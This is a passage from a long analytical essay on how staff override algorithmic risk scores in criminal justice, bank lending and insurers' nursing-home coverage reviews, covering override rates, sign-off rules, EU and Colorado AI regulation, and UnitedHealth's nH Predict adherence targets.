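A guide from the Annie E. Casey Foundation recommends a checklist of common reasons for overrides, a line for other reasons and a space for a supervisor's signature. Reasons should be specific, such as "minor threatens to harm others if released" rather than "minor is a danger to others". The guide also suggests separate boxes for parents who can't be found, can't come immediately or refuse to take the child. Each problem needs a different remedy, and none means the score was wrong.

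A checklist is less useful if it leaves out the reason staff use most. In Nebraska, officers recorded "other" for 65.8% of overrides, most often because they thought the child might not come to court. That is one of the two risks these forms are supposed to measure, so apparently many officers disagreed with the score itself.

Federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which gives each person 0 to 18 points and one of four risk levels. The level guides how closely the officer supervises them. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten's *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* describes two kinds of override, both needing a supervisor's approval. Policy overrides are for people who have committed sex offences, are persistently violent, have a severe mental illness or are young with a long criminal history. The second kind covers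 any other reason, and the officer must write a "comprehensive justification" for it.

The policy on sex offences was close to automatic. It recommended starting people convicted of these offences at the highest level while the officer looked into their background, and officers overrode the score for 77% of them. Following such a rule takes as little judgement as accepting every score. The courts have since changed the policy, and officers must now investigate before they assign a level.

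Juvenile detention has a stricter version, the mandatory detention list. If a child's case meets a criterion on the list, such as using a firearm, staff must detain the child whatever the score. These cases don't count as overrides, so a county could lower its override rate by adding burglary to the list, without releasing more children. It could also lower the rate by not counting children held overnight as detained. The foundation's guide warns against long mandatory lists and against excluding overnight stays.

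### How often staff override, and in which direction

Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues analysed 259,571 people under federal supervision between 2012 and 2017. Their paper also cites a smaller Canadian study by Guay and Parent. In *Striking a Balance* (2023), Assamidanov and Powell studied people released on parole in Georgia. Their sample includes only people whose scores were next to a cut-off between supervision levels, where officers have most reason to disagree, so its override rate is probably higher than the rate for Georgia as a whole.

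| System | Override rate | To a stricter level | To a more lenient level |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal supervision, 2012–17 | 10.6% | 10.5% | 0.1% |
| Canadian study, 3,646 people | 6.5% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| Georgia parole, 2013–15, near cut-offs | 26.3% | 11.3% | 15.0% |

(The Georgia paper's tables disagree about which kind of override was more common. Its averages for the whole sample fit only if lenient overrides were.)

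More than 99% of the federal overrides raised the person's risk level, although the overall override rate would look acceptable by the prison standard. About half were policy overrides. Discretionary overrides occurred in 5.1% of cases, just above the prison minimum, and about 98% of them also raised the risk level. Officers lowered the level of only 33 of the roughly 22,000 people whom the tool rated high risk.

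Prison overrides can also be far from evenly split. University of New Mexico's *Snapshot Analysis of the New Mexico Corrections Department's Prison Population* covers one group of 688 people in February 2024. The form scored 447 of them at the lowest custody level, but only 30 were living at that level. Staff must therefore have placed at least 417 people, or 61% of the group, at a higher level than their scores indicated. Some of these placements may have been mandatory overrides, which the 5–15% range doesn't cover.

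### Whether the stricter overrides were right

Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues conclude that federal overrides made the risk levels less accurate. Of the people whose level officers changed, 15.0% had a new arrest within two years, compared with 18.9% of everyone in the study. The researchers also measured how often a person who had a new arrest had a higher risk level than a person who didn't, counting ties as half. Among people with overrides, the figure was about 67% for the original levels and 56% for the levels after the override, while chance would give 50%. Discretionary overrides alone reduced the figure less, from 67% to 63%.

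Another possible explanation is that closer supervision prevented some arrests. If an officer correctly identifies a dangerous person and supervises them closely, and they aren't arrested, the override will look like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall arrest rate was 15.0% whether they grouped people by their old level or their new one. But both groupings contain the same people, so the overall rate had to be the same and can't show whether supervision worked.

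Assamidanov and Powell found a similar pattern in Georgia but drew the opposite conclusion. People whom officers moved to stricter supervision were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested again within three years than people whose officers followed the tool. Lenient overrides made no statistically significant difference. They conclude that officers chose people who benefit from closer supervision and saved resources on those who don't need it.

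The Georgia design can't establish this either. According to the paper, Georgia assigned officers to parolees at random, which would allow a comparison between parolees who got strict officers and those who got lenient ones. The main regression instead compares people who received overrides with people who didn't, and officers chose who received them. For instance, people with stricter overrides had fewer past arrests for property and drug offences. The regressions adjust for many recorded differences, but not for what an officer noticed and didn't record. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers pick riskier people, so the true benefit must be larger, but this assumes that officers are good at judging risk.

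An agency could settle the question by granting a random half of the doubtful requests for stricter supervision. If the people it declined to supervise more strictly were arrested no more often than others with the same score, the officers were wrong about the risk. If they were arrested more often than the people it did supervise more strictly, the extra supervision was preventing some arrests.

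Federal officers' written reasons are less ambiguous. More than half of their reasons for discretionary overrides repeated factors already in the score, such as drug problems or criminal history. Officers may have thought that the tool gave these factors too little weight, but counting them twice exaggerates them. Other overrides seem to have been about workload, such as those for people who wore electronic monitors. Supervisors approved all of these overrides, so requiring approval evidently didn't stop officers from counting the same facts twice. The data don't include requests that supervisors refused.

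### Sign-off and the missing downward overrides

This evidence doesn't show that supervisor approval or a published limit lowered the override rate. Federal officers needed approval throughout the study, so their rate can't be compared with a period without it. The Annie E. Casey Foundation says that several juvenile detention sites reduced their rates with strategies that included recording reasons, tracking which staff made overrides and requiring supervisor approval. But the sites also worked on getting parents to respond and used alternatives to detention more. Staff often detain a child when the form recommends home confinement but the county has no such programme. The county could prevent these overrides by starting one, but requiring a signature would only add paperwork.

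The federal paperwork was the same for raising a level as for lowering one, as it was at ICE, so it can't explain why officers almost never lowered a level. Fear of blame is the more likely explanation, as it was for bail judges. Research on another parole agency also suggests that officers use scores more readily to be strict than to be lenient. *Algorithmic Risk and Discretion*, a conference paper from August 2026, examines 25,611 sets of parole violations and the penalties that followed. In its preliminary results, high scores were associated with harsher penalties than the violation called for, but scores were not significantly associated with milder ones.

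A downward override can also fail to protect the person it is meant to help. In Catalonia, prison staff have lowered high scores from a tool called RisCanvi and explained why. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites reports that prosecutors then quoted the original score to oppose release. Staff who expect this have less reason to write the justification.

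### New York's rule on denying parole

New York requires its Parole Board to explain a departure from risk scores only when the decision is harsher than the scores suggest, much as Kentucky did for bail. *Parole release decision-making*, in N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs., requires a denial that departs from the risk and needs assessment to name the scale concerned and "provide an individualized reason for such departure". The Board does not have to explain such a departure when it releases someone with high scores. A companion rule in N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. requires reasons for every denial, in "factually individualized and non-conclusory terms". Both requirements date from September 2017.

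The assessment, called COMPAS, produces scores but doesn't recommend release or denial. The board must also weigh other factors set by law, including the original crime. It can therefore deny parole because of the crime, say it accepts every score, and arguably not have departed from the assessment.

Prisoners have gone to court over how much the board must write. In a case decided by Madden, a New York judge, George Hill asked for an order that the board either release him or name "each and every scale" from which it had departed, with reasons. The board had turned him down in January 2019. Yvette Green, whom the board turned down in July 2022, made a nearly identical request, according to a later decision published by New York Courts. These requests show that the board's compliance was still in dispute five years after the rule took effect, though they don't prove that the board used boilerplate.

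Courts defer heavily to the board. In *Matter of Lewis v. Stanford*, an appeal court upheld the dismissal of a prisoner's challenge in 2017, saying that parole decisions are discretionary and that courts won't disturb them if the board followed the statute, including the requirement to consider COMPAS. Under this approach, prisoners can more easily challenge a decision because it lacks a reason than because the reason is weak.

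Winning in court may not help a prisoner much either. Hill and Green both asked for a new hearing, but the board must reconsider a denial within 24 months anyway. The court decided Green's case in 2024, around the time she would have been due for another interview. A board member who writes a thin reason therefore risks little more than having to repeat a hearing.

The rule could still have changed decisions, because the board had plenty of room to improve. Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, studied decisions from before the rule and found that the board was denying parole to low-risk people who could safely have been released.

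But comparing release rates before and after September 2017 can't isolate the rule's effect, because the board's membership also changed that year. Parole Preparation Project's *New York State Parole Board Failures in Staffing and Performance* (2018), an advocacy report, says that new commissioners joined in 2017 and that only 12 of the 19 seats were filled by May 2018. It attributes heavier caseloads and shorter interviews to the vacancies. New members might release more people regardless of the rule, and shorter interviews might make written reasons less specific to each person.

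Comparing people with low and high scores, as Albright did in Kentucky, would be better. The rule should matter mostly for people with low scores, so their releases should have risen more. Even that comparison would be inconclusive if the new commissioners cared more about risk scores than the old ones. The state proposed changes to the same regulation in 2025, but they concern people who offended as minors, according to the Correctional Association of New York's *Public comment* (2025).

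### What a floor would do

A floor has the opposite effect to friction, because it gives staff who override too seldom a reason to override more. Whether that helps depends on why they weren't overriding. Suppose managers at the housing office, where the tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, introduce a 5% floor. One reviewer reads every file and has well-founded doubts, but friction has kept them from overriding at all. Another never reads the files and overrides 50 at random to reach the floor.

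| Reviewer | Errors before the floor | Overrides after it | Right | Wrong | Errors after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has doubts but is held back | 100 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 60 |
| Doesn't read the files | 100 | 50 | 5 | 45 | 140 |

The first reviewer overrides the 50 most doubtful cases and removes a net 40 errors, while the second overrides 50 cases just to meet the floor and adds a net 40. Both override rates rise from zero to 5% after the floor is introduced, so a manager who sees only the rate can't tell the reviewers apart. Requiring half of the overrides to go in each direction wouldn't help, because the second reviewer could pick 25 of each.

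An even split between upward and downward overrides doesn't guarantee accuracy, even among conscientious staff. In the Canadian study, the override rate was within the prison range and the two directions were fairly balanced, but the overrides made the risk levels less accurate for the people concerned.

Hardyman and Austin state their range for a whole prison population, not as a quota for each member of staff. An overall rate of 1% would be a reason to have someone else rescore a sample of the files in which staff accepted the recommendation. If managers told each officer to reach 5%, the officers least interested in the files could meet that target fastest.

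## Lenders: override limits and what staff do to avoid them

American prison guidance treats too few overrides as a warning sign, but banks and their regulators worry mainly about too many. A loan officer who can't override a credit score may still be able to change the figures used to calculate it. Researchers have found signs of this in the records of almost 250,000 loan applications.

### Overrides above and below the cut-off

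A credit score estimates how likely an applicant is to repay. The lender chooses a cut-off, and its software recommends approving applicants who score above it and refusing those below it. Approving someone below the cut-off is called a low-side override, and refusing someone above it is called a high-side override.

Banks track low-side and high-side overrides separately because they carry different risks and leave different evidence about whether staff were right. The bank eventually learns whether a borrower approved through a low-side override repays. It never learns whether an applicant rejected through a high-side override would have repaid, so it can only estimate whether those rejections were right.

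A combined override rate can also hide frequent overrides on one side of the cut-off. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 8,000 score above the cut-off. Staff refuse 80 of them and approve 320 of the 2,000 below it. The overall override rate is 4%, but the high-side rate is 1% and the low-side rate is 16%. If the bank divided the low-side overrides by all approved loans instead, it would report a low-side rate of 3.9%.

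In the United States, the law makes high-side overrides somewhat more work for lenders. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an applicant to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. If the score led to the refusal, the reasons come from the factors in the score, and software can list them. If the applicant passed the score and an officer refused the loan anyway, the reasons have to come from the officer's own assessment.

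### What supervisors require

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued examination guidance on credit scoring in 1997. The agency expected banks to track overrides in each direction, the reasons for them, and how loans approved below the cut-off score performed.

Overrides also raise a fair lending concern. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants with similar finances fall just below the cut-off, and officers approve 20 of the white applicants and 8 of the Black applicants. Each approval may look like a reasonable favour to a customer, but together they treat the two groups differently. The fair lending procedures that US agencies issued jointly in 2009 listed three warning signs: unclear guidance on overrides, poor records of the reasons for them, and "relatively high percentages" of overrides, with no threshold given.

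Making overrides harder won't necessarily close such a gap. If a low-side override requires a written justification and a signature, officers may make that effort mostly for customers they already know.

European rules are more detailed for banks that use their own rating models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Under Article 172(3) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, these banks must document when staff may override the inputs or outputs of a rating and who approves the overrides. They must record each override and analyse how the affected loans later perform, including a breakdown by the person responsible. This breakdown could show whose overrides are well founded, which an overall rate can't do.

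These are overrides of a rating, one step before the decision to lend. The rule covers inputs as well as outputs, so a bank must record a judgement-based change to the data even if nobody changed the final rating. The Polish job centres had no such record of the answers counsellors adjusted.

Under the European Banking Authority's 2017 guidelines, each bank should set a maximum acceptable override rate for every rating model and act if staff exceed it. The guidelines also call for a limit on how far an override can improve a rating, but not on how far it can worsen one. A better rating usually reduces the capital a bank needs, so the bank gains from leniency before the borrower has repaid anything.

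The guidelines don't give a percentage for the maximum override rate. If a bank has a 5% limit, it chose that figure itself, although a supervisor may ask why staff exceeded it. The guidelines don't set a minimum rate, though the prison guidance does.

### Giving lenders a slider

An experiment with business lenders suggests that making a recommendation easier to adjust can improve decisions. In *Machine plus man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) studied lenders that offered trade credit, which lets business customers receive goods and pay later. The lenders used another company's credit model as one input.

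The researchers worked with the scoring company to add a slider to its platform that let lenders build their own judgement into the score. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019), the lenders made credit decisions every month, and a random half of them received the slider while the others saw only the machine's output.

Lenders with the slider departed from the recommended credit lines. *Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021) reports that these departures were followed by larger falls in late payment and by larger sales orders. The larger orders matter because a lender could reduce late payment just by offering less credit, but would then expect smaller orders. Costello and colleagues attribute the results to the lenders' discretion.

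Comparing the two groups of lenders gives stronger evidence than comparing adjusted and unadjusted accounts. The slider was assigned at random, so the groups should have been similar at the start, but lenders chose which accounts to adjust. A lender might have moved the slider for customers it was already watching closely, and the extra attention might have improved payment regardless of the new credit line.

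The control group could presumably still set a credit line that differed from the recommendation, since the score was only one input. If so, the slider mainly gave lenders a convenient and visible way to use a power they already had. The lenders also bore the cost of unpaid bills, which gave them a reason to use the slider carefully. Loan officers who earn a bonus for each loan have a different incentive.

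### Entering the data again

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, studied such officers using data on almost a quarter of a million retail loan applications. The ratings used only "hard" information, meaning facts such as income that officers enter as figures or categories, so an officer's general impression of the applicant was not an input. The officers' incentives depended on how much they lent.

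An officer could enter an application, see the result, change an input and try again. Suppose the cut-off is 60 points and an applicant with a monthly income of €2,400 scores 58. The officer re-enters the income as €2,500, perhaps by counting irregular overtime, and the score rises to 61. The software now recommends approval and, as in the Polish job centres, the records show no override.

Officers can have innocent reasons for a second trial, such as correcting a mistyped number or adding a payslip the applicant has found. But innocent corrections should be about as common for applications that just pass as for those that just fail. In an earlier working paper, Berg, Puri and Rocholl compared applications on either side of the cut-off and found that officers used repeated trials to move loans over it. They found the same behaviour when the bank changed the cut-off, which is hard to explain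 as the correction of typing errors.

Loans with more trials were also more likely to default, which suggests that many of the changes made applicants look safer than they were. If officers had mostly been correcting mistakes, the extra trials should have made the ratings more accurate, and there would be no obvious reason for more defaults.

The rule for the Polish counsellors who adjusted answers needs another term here, g, for the officer's personal gain when a loan goes through. With b again the cost of changing an input, the officer changes the data on an application that the software would refuse when

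2p − 1 + g > b,

where p is still the probability that the recommendation is wrong. With b at 0.1 and no bonus, the officer needs to be more than 55% sure that the refusal is a mistake. With a bonus worth 0.5, 30% is enough, so the officer will push through applications that the software was probably right to refuse.

The study shows that when a bank bans overrides, staff can still exercise discretion by manipulating the data. It doesn't show how much of the manipulation the ban caused. If the bank had allowed overrides, officers paid by volume might have used them openly to approve the same weak loans. To separate the effect of the ban from the effect of pay, a bank would have to vary the right to override while keeping pay the same.

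Pay by itself clearly affects how loan officers rate applications. In an experiment where officers rated applications themselves, strong incentives to approve loans raised the ratings by as much as 0.3 standard deviations.

An override limit could have a similar effect to a ban once staff reach it. If an officer is allowed ten low-side overrides a month and has used them all by the 20th, the next deserving applicant has to wait, be refused or be given a more generous income figure, which could get the loan approved without an override. A manager who sees overrides fall after introducing a limit should therefore check whether repeated trials have risen. This requires a system that saves every trial, not just the last.

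### A second person's approval

Requiring a second person to approve risky loans seems to reduce defaults. Among 75,000 retail mortgage applications from February 2008 to September 2011, some needed a risk manager's involvement as well as a loan officer's, depending on thresholds for the internal rating and the loan-to-value ratio. A comparison of applications just on either side of the thresholds found that the risk manager's involvement cut default rates by more than 50%.

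This comparison could be misleading if officers changed the data to avoid the second review, for example by slightly reducing the loan amount to stay on the easier side of a threshold. The analysis therefore tracked what officers entered, to identify applications that might have moved across a threshold this way.

The risk managers reviewed certain loans whether or not the officer disagreed with the software, so the result is better evidence about having a second reader than about making disagreement harder. It supports basing sign-off on the loan's risk, so that an officer can't avoid it by agreeing with the recommendation.

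A second review can also lower the default rate without improving lending. If an officer would approve 100 loans, of which 4 would default, and a risk manager refuses 20 of them, including 3 of the 4 bad ones, the default rate falls from 4% to 1.25%, but 17 people who would have repaid don't get a mortgage. If a default costs the bank 30 units and a good loan earns 2, the bank avoids losing 90 and gives up 34. If a default costs only 5, the bank avoids losing 15 and still gives up 34, so the second review makes it worse off.

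### What loan officers add to newer tools

Letting loan officers decide doesn't always improve results. In a randomised car-lending experiment reported in *Rise of the Machines*, algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. Underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. The algorithm's advantage was also larger at thresholds where an underwriter's interests were likely to conflict with the lender's.

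This compares two ways of deciding, so it doesn't measure what people add when they review the software's recommendations. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines this using data from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. According to the study's slides, the company relied on people alone from 2016 to 2020 and on AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023. It then brought back loan officers to make the decisions, with recommendations from the AI.

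Chen and colleagues found that officers added more to profits when a decision used more "soft" information, which is hard to capture in a standard form. An officer might know why a firm's cash flow dipped, or that the owner's family would help with repayments. Officers added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

The car lending result and the Chinese one are reasonably consistent. An override is most likely to help when the officer has information the model lacks and gains nothing personally from the loan. This suggests that lenders requiring a reason would do better to ask what the officer knows that the model did not use than to ask why the officer disagrees. Many of the federal probation officers' written reasons would not have answered that question, because they repeated factors already in the score. Apparently, no lender has tested such a question against an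 ordinary reason box.

Encouraging staff to disagree may also help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment on loan evaluation by Tian Lu, an information systems researcher. Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. If a bank encourages this but punishes officers for exceeding an override limit, they will probably pay more attention to the limit.

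### SCHUFA and scores that effectively decide

Under EU law, a credit score can itself count as a decision, depending on how closely the lender follows it. The European Court of Justice ruled on this on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and to delete any she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how its scoring worked, but kept the weights secret.

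The case concerned Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts solely automated decisions much as the old British rule did. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It rejected SCHUFA's argument that the company only supplied the score and the bank made the decision.

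The court was worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone counted as making a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank how the score worked, and the bank usually wouldn't know. The agency would know, but the rules that go with Article 22 wouldn't require it to explain.

According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases, so low-side overrides were very rare. The judgment doesn't specify how many overrides would show that a bank does not draw strongly on a score. Approving two of every 100 applicants with poor scores would hardly be enough, but approving 40 might be.

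A bank's override procedures can therefore have legal consequences for the agency that supplies its credit scores. Suppose a bank starts requiring two signatures for every low-side override, and approvals of people with poor scores fall from 40 in 100 to 2 in 100. The agency's scores may now count as automated decisions because of the bank's new requirement, even though the agency hasn't changed its formula. The agency would then need one of Article 22's exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent or a law that authorises the decision and protects the person's rights.

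A bank can't settle the matter by showing that its staff can override the score, because the court looked at the score's role in practice. A low override rate doesn't settle it either, but a bank that rarely overrides the score would need evidence of what else its staff considered.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when its purpose is to detect financial fraud. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard, override or reverse its output.

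Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. It doesn't specify how much time a reviewer should have for a case.

Neither article bans one-sided reasons, supervisor sign-off or override limits. A lender could require a long form and a sceptical manager's review for every override, and still argue that its staff can override the output. A better question is whether such oversight is "effective", but the Act gives no test for when overriding becomes too burdensome.

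Lenders don't have to comply with these duties until 2 December 2027, when the rules for this group of high-risk systems start to apply, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Mills, in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026), puts the delay at 16 months and says that the oversight obligations did not change. Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, likewise dismisses the 2026 amendments as "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

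The delay was partly because the technical standards for complying with the Act were late. European Parliament Research reports that only one had appeared by October 2026, and it dealt with quality management. More detailed standards on oversight could still address how difficult it should be to override a recommendation.

### Colorado asks for evidence of disagreement

Colorado's new rules deal more directly with the conditions in which people review a recommendation. The state's attorney general adopted them on 19 November 2026, under a law on automated decisions in lending, hiring, housing and other fields. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules also expressly cover decisions about existing loans and debt collection.

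The law applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, the output must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor. The tool doesn't have to make the decision alone. California's rules, which also cover lending and take effect on the same day, are narrower in this respect because they apply only where a business decides without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they can interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

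Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, describes how Colorado's rules work in hiring. If the decision-maker sees a score or recommendation before or during the decision, the state presumes that it had a material influence. The organisation can rebut this with evidence that the person

- independently analysed substantial information other than the output,
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so,
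- had the authority to conduct their own review, and
- had the relevant expertise.

Evidence that the organisation has made a decision inconsistent with the output also counts. A manager can probably rebut the presumption with a record showing that they interviewed every candidate and read their work, but not if they just hired the top name on the list.

A loan officer with two hours to review 40 files has three minutes for each. Under the same approach, the bank would struggle to show that this was enough time to read bank statements and check an employment history, whatever authority its policy gives the officer. Few of the procedures in the earlier cases required anyone to show that reviewers had enough time.

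The rules could also give lenders a reason to want some overrides. An internal limit encourages managers to keep the override rate down, but a few recorded disagreements may help show that staff decide independently. A cautious bank could satisfy both aims by approving a few applicants below the cut-off each month and keeping their files ready for the attorney general. Like an override quota in a prison, this would be a poor substitute for review. Evidence about time and independent analysis is harder to produce this way.

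None of the evidence Staney lists covers how much harder it is to override a recommendation than to accept it. A loan officer might have half an hour for each file and formal authority to override, but still need a regional manager's signature to do so. A regulator could reasonably ask how often the manager refuses and whether officers have stopped requesting approval.

Applicants get some protection after a refusal. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, says the law will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers the data behind a refusal and let them correct errors. In Staney's account of the hiring rules, a rejected candidate can also request a human review, which the employer must finish within 45 days and in which AI "may not assist". The reviewer therefore has no recommendation to override, and the obstacles to overriding don't apply. But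 only people who ask for a review get one, and PYMNTS notes that the rules set out when companies may decline.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it may be some time before anyone tests these rules. Staney reported on 3 December that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final, and that a court had paused enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organisations have 60 days to fix a violation.

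## Post-hospital care at UnitedHealth: staff measured by closeness to the prediction

naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, reportedly set its case managers a target for how closely patients' nursing home stays should match a computer's prediction, and measured them against it. An extra week could count against a case manager even if the patient needed it. A bank's override limit, by contrast, allows a loan officer some departures from the score.

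UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private plans through which older and disabled Americans receive their Medicare benefits. After a hospital stay, a member may need weeks in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. Under Medicare's rules, the stay is covered only while the patient needs skilled care every day and can in practice get it only as an inpatient. A patient who could manage at home with a visiting physiotherapist does not qualify, so the insurer has to keep checking whether each patient still does.

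### What nH Predict estimates

naviHealth has reviewed these stays for UnitedHealth since July 2019, and uses a tool called nH Predict. A UnitedHealth subsidiary bought naviHealth in 2020 and, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024.

Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, says the tool compares each new patient with a database of about six million others. According to sworn statements filed with UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool's estimates include how long the patient will stay, how much function they will regain, how much therapy and later help at home they will need, and their risk of returning to hospital. The model's data come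 only from stays in skilled nursing facilities, and the company says it doesn't use the tool for rehabilitation or long-term hospitals.

The estimated length of stay is a prediction, not a recommendation. Even if similar patients typically left after 17 days, this patient may need a different length of stay. And if insurers cut some of those earlier stays short, the departure dates don't show when those patients were ready to leave.

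### The 3% and 1% targets

Internal documents obtained by STAT, a health news site, set a target for case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days in 2022 and within 1% in 2023, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. STAT's reporters said the target made no allowance for differences in patients' health, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024).

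The evidence on punishment is weaker. Former employees said they risked discipline or dismissal for missing the target, according to *Breaking News* (2023), a summary of the investigation. In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp and colleagues, 2026), filed in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs' lawyers say naviHealth evaluates its case managers on their adherence to the tool and disciplines or dismisses those who deviate. No court has ruled on that claim.

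STAT's *Denied by AI* calls the 1% figure an "overall target", which suggests that managers applied it to an average. Either the 3% or the 1% target would be almost impossible to meet for each patient without ending cover on the predicted date. For one patient the tool predicted 16.6 days, so a 3% margin was about twelve hours and a 1% margin about four.

A target for the average stay is only slightly easier to meet. Suppose a case manager has 100 patients in a year, each with a predicted stay of 20 days. The prediction is right on average, but individual needs vary around it with a standard deviation of 8 days. Even if the case manager makes no mistakes and every patient stays exactly as long as they need to, the average will differ from 20 days by chance, with a standard error of 0.8 days, or 4%. The case manager would miss a 3% target about 45% of the time and a 1% target about 80% of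 the time.

An average also makes one patient's stay depend on another's. A 1% margin on those 2,000 predicted days is 20 days. If three patients each need 10 days more than predicted, the case manager has to keep the other 97 patients' combined stays at least 10 days below their predicted total.

### A justified extension still counts

Suppose a patient still needs daily infusions for an infection on the predicted discharge date. If the case manager only had to give a reason for extending the stay, they could write it in a minute, and anyone reading it could see that the extension was right. Under an adherence target, the extension lowers the case manager's score as much as a delay caused by forgetting to order a wheelchair.

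The penalty also grows with each extra day. In the housing office rule, 2p − 1 > c, a written reason adds about the same amount to c for any override. Suppose instead that each day beyond the prediction costs the case manager 0.1. For a patient who seems to need two more days, c is 0.2, and the case manager extends the stay if more than 60% sure that the prediction is wrong. For nine more days, the case manager has to be more than 95% sure, and for ten, even certainty isn't enough. The target therefore discourages extensions most for the patients whom the prediction fits worst. (A case manager may also care more about a patient who stands to lose nine days than about one who stands to lose two, which would offset some of this.)

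Comparing stays with a prediction is a legitimate way to find patients who stay too long because nobody has arranged their care at home, and UnitedHealth points out that Medicare expects private plans to reduce unnecessary care. But when a stay differs greatly from the prediction, managers could read the file and hold the case manager responsible only if it showed a mistake.

### From case manager to physician

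UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides what it pays for. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a company spokesperson calls it a guide that helps families and care providers plan, and says coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. The company's sworn statements describe these steps:

1. A case manager, whom the company calls a care coordinator, plans the patient's discharge with the family and the facility. This person is usually a nurse or therapist. nH Predict helps to set the dates for reviewing the stay, though the case manager has the final say on the schedule.
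2. At each review, the case manager reads the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a physician. Case managers can't deny cover.
3. The physician, called a medical director, approves or denies further cover.
4. If the physician denies it, the patient can appeal.

The physician sees only the cases that case managers refer, so case managers decide which patients are at risk of a denial. A case manager who thinks a patient needs another week can approve it, but a target gives the case manager a reason to refer the case instead. Case managers' performance measures can therefore affect who is denied, although UnitedHealth argued in court that the measures were irrelevant because only physicians issue denials.

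Some stays may end early without a denial. A family that has spent two weeks preparing for a Friday discharge may well take the patient home that day, whether or not the patient is ready. No physician then rules on the case, and the family has no denial to appeal. So the target could shorten stays even if physicians make every denial.

Physicians protect patients more when they judge the cases independently. In an invented example, 100 patients still qualify for cover on the predicted date. Independent physicians approve 80% of the cases they receive, and physicians who defer to the prediction approve 10%.

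| | Case manager approves | Physician approves | Physician denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target, independent physicians | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| Target, independent physicians | 20 | 64 | 16 |
| Target, deferential physicians | 20 | 8 | 72 |

Even if physicians judge cases independently of the prediction, the target leads to more wrong denials, because more patients who qualify have to pass a second, imperfect review. If the physicians defer to the prediction, their review corrects few errors.

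According to the Association of Health Care Journalists, physicians sided with the algorithm even when employees argued that patients needed more time. STAT (2023) obtained internal messages from 2021 in which staff complained that people higher up were rejecting attempts to pay for longer stays. Several of those cases involved patients who needed daily infusions.

The 16.6-day prediction comes from a case that STAT reporters Ross and Herman documented from records. Two days before a patient's coverage ended, a naviHealth medical director cited the prediction when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. She belonged to another insurer's plan, so the case doesn't show how naviHealth treated UnitedHealth's members, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the tool only helps with planning.

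Until May 2023, staff also ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request for nursing home admission to a physician. UnitedHealth's lawyers say the physicians never relied on these reports to deny admission, but the sworn paragraph they cite says only that staff ran the reports and later stopped.

UnitedHealth has offered to produce documents showing that physicians' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied. That would rule out one incentive, but physicians also need enough time to review each case. naviHealth has about 1,500 case managers reviewing stays and the equivalent of 122 full-time physicians, who also handle admissions. The number of cases referred to physicians isn't public, but if each case manager referred two a day, each physician would get about 25, or less than 20 minutes per case in an eight-hour day.

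### What appeals can prove

The lawsuit alleges that patients who appeal denials based on nH Predict win more than 90% of the time. According to Potter, it also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Some people have restated the first figure as a "90% error rate" for the tool.

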